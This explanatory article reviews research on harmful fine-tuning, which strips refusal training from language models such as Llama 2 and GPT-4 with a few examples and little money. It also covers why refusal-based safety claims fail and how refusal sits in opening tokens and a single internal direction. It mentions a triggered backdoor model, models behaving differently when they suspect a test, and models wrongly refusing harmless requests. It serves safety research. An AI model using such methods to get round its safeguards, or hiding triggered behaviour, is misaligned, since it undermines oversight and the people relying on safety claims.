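# Harmful fine-tuning and what it means for claims that a released AI model refuses dangerous requests

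## What a refusal-based safety claim says, and what fine-tuning changes

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model comply with requests its developer had trained it to refuse, whether or not anyone intended that result. This matters because developers rely on refusal when they argue that a model is safe to release. A company tests the model with requests for help with weapons, fraud or hacking, then publishes how often the model refuses. That result describes only the version tested and may not hold once someone trains the model further. Experiments since 2023 have shown that a few training examples are sometimes enough to remove most refusals.

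### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Those probabilities depend on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, usually billions of them, which developers set in stages. During pretraining, software runs trillions of tokens of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the token that actually came next more probable. Predicting a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry, so the model learns some. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers struggle to remove knowledge afterwards.

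After pretraining, a model simply continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because questions often appear in lists. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model on prompts and good answers written by people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then refines the result. Raters compare the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answers they prefer, then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well.

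Refusal training is the part of this work that teaches a model to decline requests its developer judges harmful, using the same methods. Some of the written examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, and some of the comparisons reward a refusal over a harmful answer. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes instruction tuning and human feedback as the two most common ways of aligning a model, and points out that their designers did not have later training by customers in mind.

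Training a model to refuse does not remove the knowledge it gained in pretraining. Developers keep versions that don't refuse for their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one large model, mentions a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. The company used it to gauge how well the model could run a simulated influence campaign, since testing a model that refuses the task reveals little about its ability to do it.

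### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might do it to get contracts in its house style, a hospital to get notes in a fixed layout. Each example has a system prompt *s* (standing instructions from whoever runs the application), a user's message *u* and the answer *a* that the model ought to give. Write θ for the weights of the finished model and Δθ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them. With *m* examples, the standard objective, as Qi and colleagues set it out, is

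$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\ \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the changed model assigns to the whole example answer, token by token, given the system prompt and the message. The negative logarithm turns a low probability into a large penalty. An answer with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the sum, one with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one with a probability of 1 adds nothing. For each small batch of examples, the software calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the penalty, then moves it slightly in that direction. One full pass through the examples is an epoch.

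The formula is the same whatever the answers contain. A developer who does refusal training by example minimises this sum with refusals in the place of *a*. A customer who puts other answers there uses the same method to move the same weights in a different direction. The sum covers only the *m* training examples and has no term that rewards the model for keeping its old behaviour on other prompts, so whether refusal survives depends on how much the changes affect requests outside the training set. Developers can add a term that rewards the old behaviour, or mix refusals into the data.

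Low-rank adapters leave the original weights frozen and train only two much thinner matrices for each large weight matrix, which are multiplied together to produce the change to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter trains 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Training therefore needs far less memory and money, and the result is a small file that people can share separately from the model.

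### Who holds the weights

Access to fine-tuning comes in two forms, and they leave the developer in very different positions.

When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download the parameters and run or change the model, using their own data, training software and prompts. Any filter shipped with the model runs on the user's machine, and Casper and colleagues call it trivial to disable. The developer cannot see what users do with their copies or recall those copies. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose published weights were being downloaded more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues also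 note that open weights can help safety research, since the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1's weights let outside researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier.

A fine-tuning service is a paid interface through which customers train a provider's model on their own data without receiving its weights. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets an address for sending requests to the new model. In the OpenAI service that Qi and colleagues used in 2023, the number of epochs was the only training setting customers could control. The provider can therefore read the examples before training, mix in refusals of its own, test the finished model, filter requests and responses, and close the account. But the customer still chooses the answers in the formula, and training on those answers changes the weights.

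### Three claims that are easy to confuse

AI developers have begun to write safety cases, as engineers in other industries do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer can make into families. One is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, another is that the control measures around it make it unable to, and a third is that it could cause one but reliably behaves as intended. Most of what companies write about safety when they release a model fits one of these families.

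A *refusal-based claim* is a claim that a model is safe because it refused harmful requests in tests. For example, a developer might report that its model refused 98 percent of requests for help with violent crime. This kind of claim doesn't establish what the model could do if it stopped refusing.

An *inability claim* states that a model could not give serious help with a harm even if it tried. An example is "Even after further training on the subject, the model could not help a beginner make a nerve agent." In the standard form that Clymer and colleagues give, testers fine-tune the model on tasks that stand in for the harm, and it must still fail at them. The model must also be harmless on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. That is a lot to show, but a developer who has shown it has much less to fear from someone who has a copy of the weights.

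A *safeguard claim* states that measures around a model, such as filters, monitoring or limits on access, prevent harm. A developer might say, "Our filters block requests for working attack code, and we close accounts that keep asking." *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out such a claim in full for an imaginary hosted assistant. Hired testers try to get harmful requests answered, and the developer records how many succeed and how many hours the testers spend. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would spend that many hours, and checks that the expected harm stays below a set limit. The safeguards include refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans and rewards for people who report holes. It still makes sense to treat refusal separately, because it is part of the weights and is copied with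 them, while a ban or an identity check exists only as long as somebody runs the service. The example does not cover open-weight models.

Inability is the easiest of the three claims to argue, but developers are becoming less able to make it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases to rest on inability and later ones to need other arguments as models reached one dangerous capability threshold after another. This has now happened for some harms. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity capability, its first model at that level. A developer that believes this rating cannot also claim the model is unable to help an attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) therefore makes a refusal-based claim, reporting that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to break down its cybersecurity refusals, compared with 59 percent for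 the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also makes safeguard claims about classifiers and monitoring.

All three kinds of claim can appear in one document. In its September card, Anthropic judges, with some stated uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a novel biological or chemical weapon. This is an inability claim, but a partial one, because Anthropic also judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. The card also reports refusal tests and describes the filters around Fable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) makes the clearest safeguard claim, that the two are the same underlying model and that the safeguards on Fable allow the company to offer it to everyone. That claim is about the safeguards, not the weights. It is disputed which of these claims still hold once unrestricted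 copies of a model circulate.

### Where a refusal rate comes from

To measure refusal, a tester needs a set of harmful requests, a judge that decides whether each answer was harmful, and a rule for turning the verdicts into a rate. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. For every answer they gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the policy, the request, the answer and a marking scheme, and GPT-4 returned a score from 1 (harmless) to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of requests that score 5. Put as a formula, for *n* requests and a judge *J*,

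$$H = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,J(u_j, y_j) = 5\,\right]$$

where *y* is the answer that the model with weights θ gives to request *u* under system prompt *s*, and the bracket counts 1 when the judge gives the top score and 0 otherwise. Before any fine-tuning, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat had a rate of 0.3 percent in one of their set-ups, which is one request in 330.

Harmfulness rates depend on the judge more than such figures suggest. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same answers to eight automated judges. Of 520 answers from one Llama 3 model under attack, one judge rated 1.9 percent harmful and another 7.7 percent, while a human annotator rated 5.0 percent harmful. Changing only the cutoff can have a similarly large effect. With one set of 1-to-5 scores, counting every score of 3 or higher gave a rate of 4.6 percent,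 while counting only the top score, as Qi and colleagues do, gave 1.3 percent. A rate based only on top scores is therefore strict and leaves out a good deal of partial help.

Automated judges also do badly on the odd text that models produce under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and they agreed with the judge on only 1,437. Other widely used judges did little better than chance on average when tested on a balanced selection of these answers. This is a severe test, since it leaves out every answer the first judge had marked as safe, and it mostly exposes false alarms. Judges can still be useful for detecting large effects. All eight judges in the comparison by Wan and colleagues ranked a strong attack far above a weak one, though their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. A rise from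 1 to 80 percent after fine-tuning is therefore real whichever of these judges is used, but judge error may explain a rise from 2 to 5 percent.

The judges also do not measure how much damage an answer could do. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* marked an answer as harmful if the model was plainly trying to comply, even if the instructions would have failed in practice. A refusal rate therefore measures how willing a model is to comply, and cannot stand in for a claim that the model is unable to provide dangerous help.

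A published rate also depends on conditions that all appear in the formula, including the prompt. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo had harmfulness rates between 0 and 5.5 percent across the prompt set-ups that Qi and colleagues used. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1, with the same weights, gave a harmless response to 94.67 percent of harmful requests without a system prompt and to 99.53 percent with the one used on the company's own site. The share of responses not graded harmless was therefore about eleven times higher without the prompt, although Anthropic adds that it grades severely and that many of the answers it marked down discouraged the harm.

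A measured refusal rate also depends on which requests are tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its test conversations are hard cases that don't represent ordinary traffic, and that readers should not generally compare its scores with those in earlier cards. For harmless requests, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that several models wrongly refuse far more often on one standard test set than on another, because of questions like "How do I kill a Python process?", where only the wording sounds dangerous.

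A refusal rate measured in testing also predicts behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs, in 43 percent of the transcripts from its behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, that the model took the situation for a test and that this affected a choice it made. Anthropic gave little indication of the effect's size or direction. The audit examined general conduct, not refusals, but the same doubt applies to refusal tests.

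The refusal rate was measured on the model with weights θ. Fine-tuning changes the weights to θ + Δθ, so a developer who quotes the old rate for a fine-tuned model is quoting a measurement of a different model. The fine-tuned model is untested unless the customer or downloader who trained it ran the tests again.

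## 2023: the first experiments in removing refusal

In July 2023, Meta published the weights of Llama 2, a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters, including "Chat" versions with refusal training. On 22 August, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023).

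Meta and OpenAI had both worked hard to make their models refuse dangerous requests. *Llama 2* (2023) describes training on written examples of safe answers to hostile prompts, a separate reward model for safety, and a final round that taught the model to answer as if it had been told to be safe and responsible. OpenAI screened customers' training data for unsafe examples so that fine-tuned models would keep their safety features. By November, five papers had shown that a small amount of further training could undo this work.

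### Ten harmful examples

Qi and colleagues ran the widest set of experiments, on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and on Llama-2-7b-Chat, the smallest of Meta's chat models. They tested each model on their 330 prohibited requests before and after fine-tuning it on a few harmful requests paired with answers that complied. GPT-4 scored every answer. The team checked by hand that every training example was harmful and made sure that none appeared in the test. They used the same system prompt both times, so any change in the results had to come from the training.

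The table gives harmfulness rates in percent. The last three rows are for data with no harmful purpose. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 | 88.8 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8 | 87.0 | 0.3 | 80.3 |
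| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 | 91.8 | 0.3 | 80.0 |
| Alpaca, one pass | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly, one pass | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct, one pass | – | – | 0 | 18.8 |

Ten examples caused nearly all the loss of refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model fully complied with 6 of the 330 requests before training and 293 afterwards, and the training cost less than $0.20. Llama-2-7b-Chat needed about fifty examples to reach its maximum compliance rate of 80 percent. Its ten-example run took only five gradient steps, one for each pass over the data, because all ten examples fitted into a single batch. By comparison, Qi and colleagues estimate that the safety data for such models contains thousands or millions of examples.

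Ten examples with no harmful content worked almost as well, giving rates as high as 87.3 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 percent for Llama.

GPT-4 produced these numbers, so four of the researchers checked its scoring by rating 400 answers themselves and comparing the results. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.79, which is high, for separating harmful answers from harmless ones. It was 0.54 on the full five-point scale, so the exact share of top scores is less certain than the split between harmful and harmless. A much cruder method, counting the answers that contained no stock refusal phrase, gave 77.0 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo after ten examples and 90.9 percent after a hundred. The two methods' results differ by up to twelve points on these runs, which is small compared with a rise of more than seventy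 points.

The fine-tuned models still worked. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation and reasoning scored out of 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on a hundred harmful examples, which was still above the 6.86 scored by Meta's largest chat model, with 70 billion parameters. On seven legal tasks, the altered GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than the original on three and worse on four. These results matter because a model that had broken down would also stop refusing, but would be of little use to anyone. GPT-4's marking scheme also guards against counting a broken model as one that complies with harmful requests, since an answer gets the top score only if it does what the request asked.

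### Ordinary data, and safety examples mixed in

Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with answers, which developers use to make models more helpful. LLaVA-Instruct is a similar collection of questions about images. Qi and colleagues trained models on each for one pass, using Meta's recommended settings for Llama, and the harmfulness rate rose every time. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo fully complied with nearly a third of the prohibited requests. A customer who wanted only a more helpful assistant would also have weakened its refusals, and would have had no reason to check for this.

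GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell with longer training, from 31.8 percent after one pass through Alpaca to 27.3 percent after three and 23.0 percent after five. Qi and colleagues suggest that the longer runs overfitted the model, which then gave poorer answers to all requests, including harmful ones. On Llama, larger weight changes and smaller batches generally raised the rate. In both models and on every ordinary dataset, safety weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other seven categories, perhaps because the original safety data covered those four less well.

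The loss of refusal evidently depends on what the fine-tuning data contains, as well as on how far the model drifts from its original training. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca lowered its MT-Bench score from 8.00 to 6.68, a much bigger loss of general ability than the hundred harmful examples caused, yet it removed far less of the refusal.

Qi and colleagues then tried mixing refusals into the training data. With a hundred harmful examples and no refusals, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate reached 91.8 percent. Adding 10 safety examples lowered it to 72.1 percent, 50 to 26.4 percent and 100 to 23.0 percent. That was a large improvement, but the rate before fine-tuning had been 1.8 percent. When the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, 250 safety examples cut the rate from 31.8 to 21.8 percent and 1,000 cut it to 22.1 percent, compared with 5.5 percent before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues had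 expected the rate to stay above its starting level, because the original model had learned to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback and the remedy used only written examples.

Only a provider that trains the model itself can enforce this remedy. Testing the model after training does not show that it is safe if the customer is hostile. The team also produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that scored 4.2 percent on the standard test but 63.3 percent under a condition known only to whoever had trained it.

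### The same result on other models

Four other papers from October and November 2023 reached the same result in different ways. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested eight open-weight chat models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, from five organisations in several countries. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) extended the result to Meta's largest model. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat and paid people to judge the answers. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 during a testing exercise with OpenAI, before the company sold fine-tuning access to the public.

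| Study | Largest model | Examples | Cost | Harmful requests, before → after | General ability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100 | 1 GPU-hour | answered 0% → 99.5% of 200 | average of six tests 55.8 → 55.1 |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama-2-70B-Chat | not published | under $200 | refused 744 → 5 of 783 | MMLU 0.62 → 0.63 |
| Gade and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | not published | under $200 | refused 99.03% → 2.11% of 520 | broadly similar on eight tests |
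| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | under $245 | answered 6.8% → 94.9% of 59 | MMLU 0.820 → 0.813 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Two of the papers in the table count refusals and the other two count harmful answers, so the rates don't all measure the same thing. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish co-wrote both Llama 2 papers in the middle rows, and both papers use RefusalBench, a set of requests the group wrote for these tests. The other two papers came from teams that worked separately.

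Before training, the eight models that Yang and colleagues tested answered between 0 and 25.5 percent of the harmful requests. Afterwards they all answered between 98.0 and 99.5 percent. Llama 2, which had the strictest refusal training, now answered about as many as the models that had been fairly lax to begin with. By the team's count, Meta had used about 100,000 safety examples, a thousand times as many as it took to undo their effect. Fifty examples were enough to bring Llama-2-13B-Chat to 93.0 percent. Two annotators put 76 percent of the answers in the most harmful of five grades. Across all eight models, average scores on the general tests ranged from one point lower to 2.6 points higher than before training.

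Size did not protect models either. Lermen and colleagues needed only one GPU to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter model, because they trained a low-rank adapter. When they used a simple prompting trick on the unmodified models, the models still refused between 35 and 55 percent of the time. With the same trick, the fine-tuned 7-billion and 70-billion models refused nothing. The team later fine-tuned Mixtral, a newer open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and its MMLU score fell from 0.683 to 0.676.

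Gade and colleagues calculated that, at $1.50 per GPU-hour, pretraining Llama 2 13B cost Meta roughly $553,000, while removing its refusals cost less than $200, even without adapters. Three contractors, who did not know which model had written which answer, judged the results on RefusalBench and disagreed on only 3 percent of cases. They found that the altered model followed 99.5 percent of instructions in every category except hate speech, where it followed 90 percent. A separate rater scored its answers between moderately and very helpful. The team kept the model's weights, the training data and the method private.

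GPT-4, the strongest model of the day, resisted fine-tuning no better than weaker models. Zhan and colleagues got harmful answers to about 95 percent of their test requests. A smaller run suggested that about 30 training examples would have worked nearly as well, though more of the answers then came with a warning. The team estimated that OpenAI would charge only about $63 for the training, and most of the remaining cost was for paying people to write requests. The altered GPT-4 also stayed well ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.690 on MMLU, so someone who removed refusal from GPT-4 still got its greater abilities.

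### What the examples could not have taught

The 330 test requests cover malware, fraud, hate speech and much else, and ten short examples cannot contain instructions for all of it. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by Qi's team, concludes that the training probably removed a barrier to harmful behaviour that was already available, rather than adding new harmful behaviour, because the team had never trained the models on the tasks it tested.

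Yang and colleagues tested the models only on illegal activity, hate speech and malware, and left all three categories out of the training data. The rates of 98 percent and above therefore come from categories the models were not trained on. If only the individual requests had differed between training and testing, both sets could still have covered the same kinds of harm, and the models might simply have learned about fraud from examples of fraud. Leaving out the tested categories mostly rules out this explanation.

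The training data was entirely in English, yet the altered Llama-2-13B-Chat answered 98.5 percent of the harmful requests in Chinese and 92.5 percent in French, compared with under 20 percent before the fine-tuning. The model could not have learned either language from a hundred English examples, so it must have combined a new willingness to answer with language skills it already had. The examples were also single exchanges, but the model still gave unsafe answers at the second turn in 28 of 30 longer conversations.

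Copyright was a similar case for Lermen and colleagues, who added the category to RefusalBench only after training. The 70-billion-parameter model refused 1.9 percent of all 886 requests, which implies that it refused roughly a dozen of the 103 copyright requests. That share is higher than in the trained categories but still low. Many of the copyright requests were fairly harmless, though, so the result is weaker evidence than the results from the held-out categories.

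The best evidence may come from the fine-tuning runs that used no harmful data. Neither the ten harmless examples nor the Alpaca dataset could have taught a model to write malware, but training on either one made the model more willing to write it.

Zhan and colleagues also wrote 16 requests on more complex and dangerous subjects than those in their test set. The fine-tuned GPT-4 answered 10 and at first refused the other 6. It answered those 6 only after some preparatory conversation, and the unmodified GPT-4 still refused after the same preparation. Fine-tuning had therefore not removed refusal entirely, and refusal was more likely to remain on requests unlike the training examples. Research the following year examined why such small changes to the weights had such broad effects.

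### How much the 2023 results can support

The requests in these tests were mostly milder than the word "harmful" suggests. Qi and colleagues tested requests about tailored financial advice and political campaigning as well as weapons. They dropped legal advice, medical advice and high-risk government decisions from the test because the unmodified models mostly complied with such requests. The original GPT-4 answered four of the requests in Zhan and colleagues' test, which were for tax advice, an article promoting gambling, and emails for a pyramid-style marketing scheme and for payday loans. AdvBench, the public set of 520 requests that Gade and colleagues used for the refusal rates in the table, contains 24 variations on how to build a bomb but no requests about biological weapons.

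None of the five teams tested whether the answers would help an expert or a determined beginner do more damage. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they judged content without weighing how realistic or serious the harm would be. Gade and colleagues write that the severity and scope of harm from Llama 2 are unknown, and Lermen and colleagues describe the risk of misuse from the models of the time as limited. The general tests don't help much here, because a good score on MMLU doesn't show competence in a laboratory. The danger exposed by removing refusal also depends on the model. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* later found that, among Llama 3 models without their safeguards, dangerous capability grew with size.

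Counting refusals by their wording is another weak point. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that phrase matching misses refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that varies with the model's style. If a model still declined but in new words, it would count as compliant, and the experiment would overstate the damage. Phrase matching can also count a harmful answer as a refusal. Qi and colleagues describe an answer that gave full instructions for an attack on a website but was classed as a refusal because it then called such attacks illegal.

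More elaborate methods also disagree. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applied a refusal detector and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to 91,090 answers to harmful requests, and the two conflicted on 9,653, about one in ten. Errors of that size can't explain a drop from 744 refusals to 5, and for that comparison Lermen and colleagues had a person read every answer from the altered model and used whichever refusal count was higher. In the GPT-4 experiment, a person also judged the answers, but only 59 of them, and that person was one of the paper's authors.

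There is little sign that refusal training in open-weight models has become harder to undo since GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and the original GPT-4, which are far behind anything a developer would release in 2026. Removing refusals first became cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports doing so on a single GPU in 5 minutes for less than $0.50 with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and in 45 minutes for less than $2.50 with the 70-billion-parameter version. It estimates that such work took hundreds of GPU hours in 2022 and tens in 2023.

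The ten-example result has held up too. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Google's Gemma-2-2B complied with more than 70 percent of harmful requests on three tests, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B complied with 72 to 79 percent. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured the probability that a model begins its answer to a harmful request with a refusal. Across five models, that probability was between 0.52 and 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning and between 0.03 and 0.07 afterward.

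Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 are small models from 2024, so results from them are weak evidence about the strongest models. OpenAI ran a better test when it tried to undo its own refusal training on gpt-oss, the open-weight family it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that further reinforcement learning brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero, while the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

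## 2024: why refusal is easy to remove

The 2023 experiments showed that ten examples could undo safety training built on thousands, but not why. In 2024 researchers looked for the cause in the order in which a model writes its answer, in the parts of the network that produce a refusal, and in the difference between what pretraining and safety training teach. Their explanations overlap, and several can be true of the same model, but they lead to different predictions about what would make refusal harder to remove. Researchers have since tested some of those predictions.

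### Refusal in the opening words

An answer that opens with "I cannot" usually goes on to decline, because that is how such sentences continue in ordinary text. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a follow-up to the 2023 work, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training uses this pattern as a shortcut, changing mainly the first few tokens of an answer and leaving the rest of the model's behaviour much as it was after pretraining. They call this shallow safety alignment.

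The two chat models they studied refused in very uniform words. On the 330 prohibited requests from the 2023 experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1 percent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma 7B chat model opened 96.7 percent with "I am unable". The team then made the base versions of both models, which had no refusal training, start their answers with a refusal. Those few words alone had most of the effect of safety training. The Llama base model's harmfulness rate fell from 68.6 percent to 2.1 percent when every answer began "I apologize, but I cannot", and Gemma's fell from 85.4 percent to 1.0 percent.

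To find out where the chat and base models differ, the team took a harmful answer *y* to each request *x* and compared the two models' predictions for the next token at every position *k*, given the harmful tokens already written:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here π is a model's probability for a token, and the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero where the models' probabilities match and grows as they move apart.

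An example with invented numbers shows why the position matters. Suppose a harmful answer has two steps, an opening and a continuation, and the model either complies or declines at each step.

| Step | Base model: comply / decline | Chat model: comply / decline | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 2.22 |
| Continuation, after a compliant opening | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.02 |

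The base model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.90 and, once it has begun, completes it with probability 0.95, so it gives the whole answer with probability of about 0.86. For the chat model, the two probabilities are 0.01 and 0.90, which multiply to 0.009. The chat model is therefore about 95 times less likely to give the whole answer, but almost as likely to complete one it has begun. If fine-tuning only restores the chat model's probability of beginning the answer to 0.90, its probability of giving the whole answer rises to 0.81.

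In the real models, Llama and Gemma, the divergence was also much larger over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data and the reward. People who write example refusals do not start helping with a crime and then stop. Reinforcement learning scores only the answers the model produces, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening that the reward could penalise. Later tokens therefore get little safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat completed a harmful answer 42.1 percent of the time when given its first five tokens, and 57.0 percent of the time when given the first forty.

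This also helps explain why harmful fine-tuning works so quickly. Training pushes hardest on tokens to which the model gives a low probability. In the invented example, the compliant opening adds 4.6 to the training penalty and the continuation adds only 0.1, so nearly all the pressure to change comes from the opening. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a hundred harmful examples, the gradients were by far the largest at the first few token positions. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two training steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

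Their strongest evidence comes from repeating the fine-tuning with a limit on how far the model's token probabilities could move. With a loose limit on every token, the harmfulness rate was 86.2 percent. Tightening the limit on only the first five tokens reduced it to 4.6 percent. Such a limit cannot protect downloaded weights, but the result shows that this model's refusals depended mostly on the opening tokens.

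### Pushing refusal deeper

If shallowness is the problem, a model that can still refuse halfway through a harmful answer should be harder to corrupt. Qi and colleagues tried to build such a model by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the example answer began with up to a hundred tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness, which fell only slightly. When they supplied the first forty tokens of a harmful answer, the new model continued harmfully 4.5 percent of the time, compared with 57.0 percent for the original model.

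The team then fine-tuned both versions on the same data. The table gives harmfulness rates in percent after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Original chat model | Model with deeper refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 |
| 100 examples with no harmful content, written to weaken refusal | 79.5 | 53.9 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.8 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 0.9 |

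Deeper refusal mostly survived fine-tuning on ordinary data but not on hostile data, though the hostile data did less damage than it did to shallow refusal. This is about what one would expect, because harmful examples contain whole answers, and training on them raises the probability of the later tokens as well as the opening ones. The test was also limited. Meta has not published its safety training data, so the researchers could only add depth to a finished model, using a few hundred examples. A developer that trained for depth from the start might do better.

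Later work suggests that developers can choose how far into an answer refusal training reaches. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Across three models, average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0 with a staged form of preference training, compared with 3.3 with the standard method. The staged models were also more resistant when testers supplied a harmful opening to the answer.

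Another result is harder to explain with the shallow-alignment account. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba coding model on harmful code examples, then gave it 110 harmful requests. In 83 cases the model began with a refusal but then produced harmful content. This happened even in 22 of the 32 cases where the probability of a refusing opening was above 0.9. In the base models of 2024, opening with a refusal almost always led to a safe answer. Fine-tuning this model had therefore changed what followed the refusal while leaving much of the opening intact. The finding covers one model and one training set, but it suggests that protecting the first few tokens will not always be enough.

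Under the shallow-alignment account, a standard refusal test mostly measures how a model begins its response, because the first words it generates largely determine whether it refuses. Two models can both refuse 99 percent of requests even if only one would recover after starting a harmful answer. To show that a model can recover, a developer has to report how it behaves once a harmful answer is under way. Even a good result would be little evidence of how the model would behave after hostile fine-tuning.

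### One direction and a few percent of the weights

Other research studied what happens inside the network. As a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads and updates this list. A direction is a fixed pattern across the list. Researchers can measure how strongly the pattern is present, and can suppress or strengthen it.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared this internal activity on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In every model they found one direction on which refusal depended. Suppressing it nearly eliminated refusals, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be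 "dangerous and potentially harmful".

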